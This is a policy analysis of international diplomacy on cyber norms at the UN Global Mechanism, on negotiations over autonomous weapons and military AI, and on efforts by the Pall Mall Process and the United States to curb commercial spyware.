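The territory norm depends on what a government knows and what it must then do. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* gives the example of online fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. Their locations are known, and some local authorities protect them. The article argues that the host states are breaking a binding duty of due diligence, and that nobody has applied the rule. Other governments might not accept this argument, since Digital Watch's *UN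 Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports that most states recognise due diligence in cyberspace but agree that they still need to work out what it requires.

### What consensus left out

Lewis observes that if the main problems online are crime, espionage and warfare, the expert groups and working groups did not address them. Crime belongs to a different UN office, and states have agreed on a binding convention about it, also after a Russian proposal. Diplomats routinely keep espionage out of UN negotiations. The groups discussed offensive operations only in general terms and set aside privacy and data protection as outside international security.

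The crime convention suggests that governments will accept some binding rules on computers. They find it easier to agree on limits for criminals than for their own agencies, as the security scholar Dorothy Denning predicted in 2001. No major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations, and under a consensus rule any one of them could have blocked a text that required it to do so.

In the 2015 expert group, for example, Russia and China objected to naming the laws of war among the norms, arguing that this would legitimise conflict in what ought to be a "zone of peace". The experts compromised by listing four principles from those laws (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) in the section on international law, without naming their source. The 2021 expert report named international humanitarian law, the usual modern term for the laws of war, but noted that it applies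 only in armed conflict. The working group's 2025 report leaves it out again.

Lewis considers the zone-of-peace idea absurd because the two states proposing it have large offensive programmes. But he adds that some Western governments did not mind the deadlock, since it preserved their own freedom of action.

Diplomats may also agree to a UN norm without committing the people who run their country's cyber operations. Devanny quotes the security researcher Dave Aitel, who wrote in 2017 that every government disagrees internally about limits on offensive operations. While the foreign ministry negotiates the wording of a norm, the armed forces and intelligence agencies defend their freedom to operate, or simply carry on.

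### A treaty or voluntary norms

Digital Watch summarises several arguments for a treaty. Some supporters think cyberspace is too unusual for existing law to govern. Others accept that the law applies but see gaps in it, or want a treaty to settle how it applies. Russia has pushed hardest for a treaty. China has been somewhat less insistent lately, though at the Global Mechanism's first meeting it was the only delegation to stress that developing the rules further matters as much as carrying out the existing ones.

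Western governments reply that international law already binds states online, and that a new treaty would cause confusion and set back progress. Lewis adds that the technology is changing too quickly for a treaty and that Russia wants to use one to restrict speech. Russia's statement at the July 2026 plenary gives some support to the claim about speech. Its delegate named undermining sovereignty and interfering in internal affairs among the most dangerous uses of the technology, according to *Всемирный механизм в действии*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A treaty built on that concern could easily cover foreign news and political criticism.

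The treaty's opponents have the stronger argument on verification, because a binding ban on hidden intrusions would be as hard to check as a voluntary one. A state that already ignores the voluntary norms could also ignore a treaty. But a treaty would give the victim of a breach a legal claim, which matters more to a small state than to a large one that can retaliate.

It is hard to tell how many states want a treaty. Digital Watch reports that most see no need for one. In 2023 the First Committee backed a Russian text by 112 votes to 52, with 11 abstentions, according to United Nations meeting coverage. The text recommended that states keep discussing norms, including the need to discuss additional binding obligations. Voting for more discussion did not commit states to a treaty, so the result is compatible with Digital Watch's report. The committee also approved a competing resolution on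 a "programme of action" for responsible behaviour, so some delegations evidently supported both.

Some states take positions between the two camps. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Armenia's delegate supports the existing norms and accepts that states could add more voluntary ones over time. Pakistan's delegate calls for clear commitments that healthcare, energy and water stay off-limits in both war and peace, and for international "guardrails" on offensive capabilities.

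### Who may take part

Private companies own and run much of the infrastructure that the norms are meant to protect, but states have never been comfortable negotiating in front of them. Lewis describes a 2013 dinner at the German mission to the UN, organised for the expert group by a large American technology company. When the host asked whether any of the negotiators wished to speak, none did, and the dinner ended soon afterwards.

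The rules on attendance are now more open on paper. Organisations accredited with the UN's Economic and Social Council can attend the Global Mechanism's plenaries. Any other organisation can apply, but a single state can block it without giving a reason.

In the first round in 2026, 92 organisations applied and states blocked 50 of them. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that Russia objected to 43, including universities, think tanks and security companies from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Oceania. The organisations cannot appeal. The chair may consult the objecting states for up to three months but cannot overrule them. Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that this hurts poorer states most, because rich governments can consult their own companies at home. Both writers belong to blocked organisations, so they are not neutral, but the number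 of objections does look more like the result of a general policy than of judging each applicant separately.

According to Kommersant, Russia's explanation is that participants should be objective and that some of the applicants had made politicised assessments. European states also turned down some Russian organisations. At the same plenary, Russia, which has kept several companies out of the talks, asked the Mechanism to discuss the "militarisation of the private sector", by which it means large technology companies that present themselves as neutral while working for armed forces and intelligence agencies.

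Lewis doubts that admitting outsiders to the talks would help with the hardest subjects. He argues that states with advanced capabilities won't discuss them in front of outsiders, and that two major cyber powers won't engage seriously if companies and campaign groups are present. He may well be right about offensive operations, but his argument is much less persuasive for ransomware or the protection of power grids, where the people who know most about an attack often work for the company that suffered it or the one that detected it.

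### The Global Mechanism's first year

The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years it holds a plenary and meetings of two thematic groups. A review conference in the fifth year can change how the Mechanism works but does not decide whether it continues. It still makes decisions by consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that lacking a deadline is a drawback of a permanent body, since the working group reached agreement partly because its mandate was about to expire.

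Delegates spent the organisational session, on 30 and 31 March 2026, almost entirely on procedure. Russia opened by disputing how UN officials had handled the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, Iran and Russia then wanted to correct the wording of one agenda item. The European Union and Canada said this would reopen an agreed text.

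The longest dispute concerned the "co-facilitators", the diplomats who chair the thematic groups and steer their agendas. López proposed to consult states and then appoint two for each group herself, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Russia, supported by Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba, insisted that all members must approve them by consensus. The session closed without settling either question.

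States largely resolved both issues at the first substantive plenary on 20–24 July. They adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 without objection. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, López confirmed Australia and Egypt as co-facilitators of one group and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the other, although some states, such as Nicaragua and Venezuela, still wanted a formal election or explicit consensus. Delegates then discussed threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity building, and held a dialogue with outside organisations. The threats that most concerned them included ransomware, damage to undersea cables, AI and states' use of proxies.

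The main camps kept their positions. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAMIB, emphasises Russia's call for binding agreements and a better contact directory. The European Union asked for progress on the existing norms and circulated examples of how it carries them out, according to the EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026).

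In October the dispute resumed in the First Committee, where Russia had submitted a draft resolution favouring a binding treaty. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that Ukraine's delegate said Russia was trying to control the Mechanism from outside because it could not do so from within. Russia called the accusations baseless and described its text as neutral.

The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time in New York on 7–11 December 2026. One will discuss emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure, and the other the basic capacities that states need to protect that infrastructure and carry out the agreed framework. López has set up a pool of experts to brief them and promised guiding questions in advance.

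Some states think these groups, being informal, can hear experts whom the plenary rules would exclude, while others want the same rules everywhere. The groups can't make decisions themselves. In March, Brazil warned that they could produce only discussion unless the plenary has a fixed procedure for accepting their recommendations. It proposed a short formal segment for decisions.

### Have the norms restrained anyone?

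Devanny thinks the UN talks have achieved very little. Cybercrime has grown since states agreed not to tolerate it on their territory, and "pre-positioning", or gaining access to infrastructure before a possible attack, seems worse than it was in 2015. Publicly naming the state behind an operation does not appear to deter that state much. Russia has harboured cyber criminals with little damage to its reputation worldwide.

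States have also been reluctant to let anyone measure their compliance. The working group's chair drafted a voluntary checklist of practical steps for each norm. Lewis thought it set a very low standard, with items such as acknowledging receipt of a message. States declined to adopt even this checklist in July 2025 because several objected that a universal list ignored national and regional differences.

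Continued attacks are good evidence that the norms don't reliably prevent attacks, but weaker evidence that the norms have no effect, since outsiders cannot see the attacks that governments decide against. Anyone who claims the norms have an effect still needs evidence for it, and the best place to look is in what governments say about each other.

At the July plenary, Romania's delegate recalled that a week earlier the country had joined other EU members and allies in condemning cyber operations by groups under Russian control. The delegate then asked the thematic groups for recommendations on carrying out the existing norms. A government making such an accusation can cite norms that Russia itself accepted, because the General Assembly endorsed the 2015 norms by consensus (ICT4Peace, 2026). This gives accusers a common vocabulary and makes it harder for the accused to dismiss the rules as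 a Western invention, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the accusation.

The contact directory is a more practical achievement. Dominioni and Persi Paoli see confidence-building as one of the areas where the second working group made the most concrete progress. The UN secretariat regularly tests whether the listed officials respond, though states have given very mixed accounts of how useful the directory is. Lewis regards such worldwide measures as largely symbolic. Most UN members are unlikely ever to attack one another, and the few that might do so cannot deal with each other directly through the Mechanism. The directory may well help a small country under a ransomware attack, but it is a poor substitute for a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

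The working groups were open to all UN members, so every government had a say and became familiar with the norms, which Lewis thinks may be the groups' most valuable contribution. They also helped to make capacity building a central part of UN cyber work. Devanny considers it cyber diplomacy's greatest tangible success, but warned in 2025 that the United States and Britain were cutting the budgets that fund it. He expects more from regional and smaller groups, and from coordinated pressure on the offending states, than from talks among all UN members. Some governments, however, distrust any initiative outside the UN, such as the British and French talks on commercial hacking tools.

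### Lewis's explanation and his proposed norm

Lewis thinks the talks lack urgency because cyber attacks do not threaten any major power's existence. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into decades of negotiation over nuclear weapons, space and conventional forces. No cyber attack has had a comparable effect. Heads of state deplore the problem in their annual UN speeches but make no specific proposals.

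This explains the low political level of the talks well, but states can agree to arms control without fearing annihilation. The naval powers did so in 1922 when they limited their battleships, although battleships were far easier to monitor than hidden intrusions are.

Lewis still wants the Mechanism to take up the subjects that earlier groups avoided. He would start the discussion of espionage with theft for commercial gain, which the United States and China promised in 2015 not to support. To strengthen accountability, he would refer more cyber cases to the Security Council, whose decisions bind all members. But Russia, China and the United States can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to act against the states with the largest cyber forces.

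Lewis's most specific proposal is that states agree not to plant malware in another country's infrastructure in peacetime to disrupt it later. This would close the gap in the 2015 infrastructure norm, which does not clearly cover malware that has been planted but not yet used. He would support the agreement with exchanges of information about military doctrine, budgets and the size of cyber forces. He concedes that no state will renounce surprise attack, that governments could argue over the meaning of "peacetime", and that an international inspectorate would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable.

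Another problem is that an intruder need not plant anything destructive in advance. Someone with secret access to a power company's network can use it for spying, which the norm would still allow, and install the malware only on the day of the attack. The company's engineers could seldom prove which purpose the intruder had in mind. The norm would be most useful in the rarer cases where investigators find code whose only plausible use is to shut something down.

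## What have states agreed on autonomous weapons and military AI?

States have not agreed on any binding rule specifically for autonomous weapons. The governments that want one have tried more routes than the cyber diplomats did: consensus talks in Geneva, majority votes at the UN and, for military AI in general, a series of summits whose texts any government could endorse.

### Three years of drafting in Geneva

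The consensus talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The current dispute is over whether to add a protocol on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

At the 2021 review conference, most parties already wanted to negotiate new law. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for stopping them, and the conference agreed only to ten days of further talks. In 2023 the parties gave an expert group three years to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

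The group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the results at a preparatory meeting the following week. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records that the experts had agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and on the need for "control and human judgment" to comply with the laws of war. They also agreed on measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

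Their description depends on what a system can do. The experts considered definitions based on a system's purpose or main function but did not adopt them, according to in den Bosch in another UN transcript, from the group's last day. A weapon fits the description if officers give it a category of target, such as tanks, and let it choose which ones to hit, but not if they pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it.

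This avoids the argument over what a machine is for, which helped make the anti-satellite talks fail. But the capability may exist only in software, so an update could make an ordinary drone fit the description without changing how it looks. The experts did not settle when a modified system needs a new legal review, a state's own check that a weapon is lawful.

States also had to cut a good deal from the text to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some of the fundamental changes at the last minute.

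Türkiye accepted the text only after stating its own interpretation for the record. In its view, the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument, and no state has to share source code or training data. An inspector would probably need at least the source code to determine what a weapon could do.

### The November conference

By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the experts' draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, launch treaty negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that drew on Reuters, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

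On the first day of the talks, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that this forced delegates to meet informally. Later in the week, Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday.

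Accounts differ on who was to blame. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swissinfo report that names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the United States had sought a compromise, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

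Both accounts may be right. While Russia was objecting, the United States did not have to choose between accepting a treaty mandate and blocking it alone. The United States had proposed a five-year timetable for any negotiations, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted one year. China's position is untested for the same reason. The Guardian counted China among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, but in 2021 it had backed a ban only on using such weapons.

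The Guardian also listed France and Germany among the opponents of binding law. This is hard to reconcile with France's statement in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. At the conference, France promoted a mix of binding and voluntary provisions.

At UN talks on autonomous weapons, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, though she also acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)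 that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

The 2021 mandate was also to "elaborate", but only "possible measures". The parties have now agreed to produce an instrument and have a draft to start from, which is real but very slow progress. However, the decision on legal force also requires consensus, so every state that objected in November can object again in 2028.

### What a vote can do

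In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The ICRC says 163 states backed it. The five states that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

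Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has hardly changed while the demands have grown. The 2024 resolution asked only for informal talks in New York, and Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* gives the committee vote as 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The 2025 resolution, which Stop Killer Robots found disappointing, merely encouraged further exchanges. It passed the full Assembly by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

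Fewer governments would push for a treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution. Only about 100 of them did so in Geneva a month later. This is partly because many UN members do not belong to the Convention, but also because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little, since the Assembly can only make recommendations on a subject like this.

The UN General Assembly can set up treaty negotiations that no single state can block. In December 2016 it voted to open talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the participants adopted one in July 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

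States can also negotiate outside the UN. In 2006, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, all among the seven sponsors of this November's proposal, joined the Holy See and Sweden in asking the same Convention for a mandate to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions (UN, *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument*, 2006). The Convention's members did not grant it, and a group of states concluded a ban on their own in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the ban.

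A treaty of this kind binds its members and may embarrass states outside it, but embarrassment depends on evidence. Unexploded cluster munitions remain where they fell, and anyone can photograph them. A government accused of letting a drone choose its own target can reply that an operator approved the strike, so stigma will probably restrain states less here than it did with mines.

### The summits on military AI

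The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting, and produce voluntary texts.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
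| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 40 by 26 February, 45 on a later official list | No | No |

The first two totals and the February count of 40 come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The 45 names come from an undated list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Even 45 is little more than half of the 85 states that attended.

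The A Coruña text contains 20 principles. They include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security" (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). An international commission set up through the summits had recommended going further, but states adopted neither its proposed binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons nor its proposed permanent forum for dialogue.

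Neither the United States nor China is known to have explained its refusal, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The best evidence of American motives is a vote three months earlier, in 2025, when the United States opposed a UN resolution on military AI that did little more than arrange a three-day informal discussion. It had supported the resolution's predecessor in 2024. According to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a record of the debates by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, American diplomats said the 2025 resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" and that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty. Since the United States opposed even an informal discussion, it was unlikely to endorse the 20 principles.

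China had already opted out in Seoul, so the change of administration in Washington cannot explain its absence. It may prefer forums where it has a veto. In September it told the other parties in Geneva that it supported developing rules within the Convention. According to Waldersee's sources, tension between the United States and Europe also made some governments hesitate to sign anything, and a UN researcher who advised on the process said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies.

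The United States also launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit in 2023. Governments that endorse it agree, among other things, to review the legality of their systems, train operators, test the systems thoroughly and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration has no expiry date, but its practical standing is doubtful now that the United States votes against much milder UN texts.

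### Do states need new rules?

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that autonomy may reduce the harm they do. It wants each state to decide how to exercise human control. The ICRC replies that the existing rules assume someone can foresee what an attack will do. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander would then struggle to judge whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate.

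The two sides agree that humanitarian law applies but disagree about how much it already requires. When supporters proposed "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the United States replied that this was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called it subjective. These objections have some merit, and supporters would do better to defend such a rule as a new obligation than to present it as a restatement of old ones. But if the rule is new, existing law does not settle the matter, which weakens Russia's main argument.

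Another objection is that it is too early to write binding rules. Singapore warned in September against a premature treaty, and India does not want rules that impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. This argument is weaker now that the experts have agreed on a description of the weapons, which the United States itself praised as an advance. Some technical questions are still open, such as how to review modified systems. Austria argues that another round of discussion will not settle them, which seems reasonable after more than ten years of talks.

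The objection about rivals is harder to answer. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments at A Coruña as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but afraid of restricting themselves more than their adversaries. Singapore added that a treaty without the states that lead in these weapons would hardly be effective. Supporters can reply that armed forces have their own reasons to want weapons they can predict and control, so some limits would put them at little disadvantage even if a rival ignored them. That argument holds for testing and training requirements, but not for a limit that slows a weapon down in combat, for example by making it wait for a human to approve each target when enemy jamming may cut the radio link.

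### Membership against content

The coalition that endorsed the A Coruña principles has not clearly written stronger rules than the Geneva forum, even though Russia has a veto in Geneva. The principles cover more uses of AI, but the Geneva experts produced the more precise text on weapons, including a description that all the main military powers accepted. Even without the United States, China and Russia, the coalition could not ask for much, because many of its members are developing such weapons themselves and worry about the same rivals. Ukraine, South Korea and Britain endorsed the principles, as did Türkiye, which rejects a binding instrument in Geneva.

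The General Assembly's votes show more directly how stronger demands reduce support. On 1 December 2025 it adopted the military AI resolution by 167 votes to 5. On the same day, a text demanding human control over nuclear command systems received 118 votes in favour, with 9 against and 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, Britain, Russia and the United States among the opponents. The United States and China had affirmed the same principle to each other a year earlier, so at least some of the resistance was probably to accepting a demand from other states.

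The fall in endorsements between Seoul and A Coruña is weaker evidence, because the texts became more concrete at the same time as relations between the United States and its allies worsened.

If the Geneva talks fail again in 2028, the sponsors could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as states did for cluster munitions. Russia could not dilute that treaty, but the sponsors might lose some of their own supporters. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the subject out of the Convention, and South Korea stressed the need to keep all the major states involved.

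## What can a coalition of willing states do about commercial spyware?

A coalition led by Britain and France has agreed on a voluntary code for governments that buy or regulate spyware. In November 2026 it also agreed on voluntary guidelines for the companies that sell it. The measures that have cost vendors money came from elsewhere, mainly the US government and a lawsuit by WhatsApp. There is little public evidence that governments overall now buy less spyware or abuse it less.

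### What the market sells

Spyware such as Pegasus usually gets into a phone through a flaw in the phone's software. In a one-click attack the target has to open a link, while a zero-click attack requires no action from the target. Predator, spyware from a group of companies called Intellexa, lets its operator see everything that happens on the phone and switch on the microphone and camera, according to the cyber security news site The Record.

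The trade includes more than finished spyware. Dwyer (2025), in *Prefiguring responsibility*, describes a market in which some people find software flaws, others turn them into exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and others build tools or sell break-ins as a service. The same skills are used in penetration testing, where a company pays experts to attack its network and find weaknesses to repair. Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, traced 435 entities in 42 countries in the spyware market alone.

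British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse*, from the campaign group Freedom House, counts 49 governments suspected of having sophisticated spyware or tools for extracting data from phones. The British figure covers a wider range of products, and buying one does not prove abuse.

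Encryption stops police and intelligence agencies from reading messages in transit, so they want spyware, which reads them on the phone. The richest states can develop such tools themselves. Alexandra Paulus of the German research institute SWP told Panagiotopoulos that governments whose armed forces and intelligence agencies have fewer resources consider bought tools important to their national security. A limit on purchases would therefore be harder on them than on the United States or Britain. States also have no agreed standard for legitimate spying on which to base a limit, because diplomats keep espionage out of the UN talks.

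Much of the harm falls on people who are not being spied on. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 155 technology companies, objects that the market rewards people for exploiting flaws instead of reporting them to the manufacturer. A flaw that a spyware vendor keeps secret remains unfixed on every similar device. Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) mentions one such flaw, found by the research group Citizen Lab, that led Apple to issue a security update for over a billion devices.

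### The Wassenaar controls

Governments first tried to restrict the spyware trade through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members must all agree on what goes on its export-control list. The members include Russia and most Western arms exporters but not China or Israel, although Israel uses the list in its own export law.

In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which they defined as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also extracts data, alters data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They left the software itself uncontrolled, so that people who carried an infected phone across a border would not be exporting a controlled item.

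Security researchers objected that this description also fitted defensive work, since penetration testers use software that generates and delivers exploits. The control on technical knowledge was potentially worse, because a researcher who reports a flaw often has to show how to exploit it, and explaining this to a manufacturer's engineers in another country is an export. This is again the problem of distinguishability, because the attacker and the person repairing the flaw may need exactly the same code.

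The European Union added the controls to its own list in 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a strict version that would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. It received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile, and said that July that it would rewrite the rule. The critics had some grounds for concern. HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because it found Japan's version of the rules too complicated, even though the organisers passed the flaws on to manufacturers.

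In 2016 the United States decided to renegotiate the Wassenaar text. The revision of December 2017 exempted technical knowledge shared for vulnerability disclosure (reporting flaws so that they can be fixed) or for responding to cyber incidents. It also narrowed the control on software from tools that "communicate with" intrusion software to tools for its command and control. The American rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

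Licensing was another weak point. Italy applied the 2013 controls but gave Hacking Team, a vendor in Milan, a broad licence to sell abroad. Italy withdrew the licence in 2016, after leaked emails exposed the company's dealings with repressive governments.

Unlike the later coalition, Wassenaar produced a rule that companies can break the law by ignoring. Its members agreed that rule by consensus in 2013, but the need for consensus makes the control list slow to correct, and Russia's membership has made new controls harder to agree since the invasion of Ukraine. Britain and France took a different route but have not abandoned export controls. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) explains to the coalition's members how to use them on intrusion tools.

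### A code for governments

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024, inviting companies, academics and campaign groups as well as states. The opening declaration, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2024), accepted a need for "legitimate and responsible" development and use of intrusion tools, so the process did not set out to ban them. By early 2025, 26 governments, the African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council had signed the declaration, according to RUSI's *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*.

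The second conference, in Paris in April 2025, produced the most important text so far, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). The code is voluntary and has four pillars.

* **Accountability** covers the regulation of the market. Supporters should license an export only to a specific end user and for a defined lawful purpose, and should identify ways to impose costs, such as prosecution or travel bans, on people who benefit from irresponsible use.
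* **Precision** concerns a government's own use, which it should limit to what is necessary for lawful purposes such as national security or investigating serious crime.
* **Oversight** means that a court, a legislature or another independent body can review that use.
* **Transparency** includes knowing who one's vendors are and having a defined process for deciding what to do about newly discovered software flaws.

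A government that did all this would be much more careful than most are now. But 17 of the Code's 47 listed practices begin with the word "exploring", including some of the most useful, such as excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts. A state could explore these practices for years without adopting them and still keep its word. Freedom House also criticises a passage that leaves decisions on using the tools to "nationally determined principles" and lists proportionality and necessity only as possible examples.

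Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, goes further, arguing that the Process has moved governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it, and so helps to normalize it. The Process also leaves out tools that governments develop for themselves. She is right that a code of responsible use cannot create the kind of stigma that campaigners attached to land mines. But governments that already rely on spyware were unlikely to sign a ban, and many of the governments that needed persuading took part in the Process.

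### Who supports it

Forty-five states and international organisations attended the Paris conference, according to the French Foreign Ministry (2025). The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand* reports that 21 countries signed the Code there. The update log on the UK government's page for the Code shows that 25 states supported it by the end of that month and 27 by October 2025, after Latvia and Belgium joined. The total was still 27 in July and November 2026.

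The United States attended the conference without signing but joined later that month. By contrast, it rejected the voluntary texts on military AI. A likely reason for the difference is that it already had stricter domestic rules on spyware, so the Code required it to change almost nothing and put pressure mainly on others.

Neither Israel, where NSO Group is based, nor India, which also hosts vendors, takes part. Panagiotopoulos quotes Paulus as calling Spain's absence "striking". Canada, Australia and New Zealand signed the 2024 declaration but not the Code. The Record suggested that elections might explain why Canada and Australia had not signed, but both countries had voted by early May 2025 and still have not joined.

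Paulus defends the initiative's small membership. She argues that earlier cyber initiatives gathered many states but achieved little, whereas this one has a narrow subject and includes countries that matter to it. Some of these countries host spyware vendors or parts of their corporate structures, and others have had serious spyware scandals.

| Country | Place in the market | Code for states (2025) | Industry guidelines (2026) |
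|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Great influence over vendors and investors | Yes | Yes |
| Italy, Luxembourg | Host vendors or parts of them | Yes | Yes |
| Poland | Serious abuse cases | Yes | Yes |
| Greece, Hungary | Serious abuse cases; companies in the Intellexa group | Yes | No |
| Ireland | A company in the Intellexa group | Yes | No |
| Israel, India | Host vendors | No | No |

### Guidelines for the companies

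The right-hand column of the table refers to a text that governments adopted on 11 November 2026, at the third conference. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries attended and 14 endorsed the text. *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*, published by a Greek news site, lists the 14. All except the Bahamas and Costa Rica had already signed the Code.

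Fifteen supporters of the Code did not endorse the guidelines. Their reasons are not public, and some may join later, as the United States did in 2025. Still, the guidelines lack the endorsement of Greece, Hungary and Ireland, the three EU countries where the United States has blacklisted companies in the Intellexa group. Their governments are among those best placed to apply the guidelines.

Under the guidelines, companies that develop, sell or finance intrusion tools should check who their customers are and who ultimately owns those customers. Contracts should forbid resale without approval. Companies should stop sales and technical support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, and should "consider" remedies for victims.

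The Pall Mall guidelines carry no penalties. Governments have endorsed them, but companies are not required to join any scheme. By contrast, the rules on private military companies, which were one of the models for the Pall Mall Process, consist of the non-binding Montreux Document for states and a separate code that RUSI describes as binding on member companies.

Campaigners had asked for more. The digital rights group Access Now wanted mandatory technical "kill switches", stronger checks on customers and more transparency, according to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. A kill switch, which would let a vendor disable its product after a sale, would probably prevent more abuse than any amount of checking beforehand, because a customer's conduct can change after the contract is signed. But it would also give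 a foreign company power over an intelligence agency's operations, which few agencies would welcome.

### American penalties

The United States started earlier and penalised vendors. In November 2021 it put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that bars American firms from supplying listed companies with technology without a licence. The US Commerce Department's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) justified this with evidence that the two had developed spyware and supplied it to foreign governments. HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List* records the later addition of four companies from the Intellexa group, in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia.

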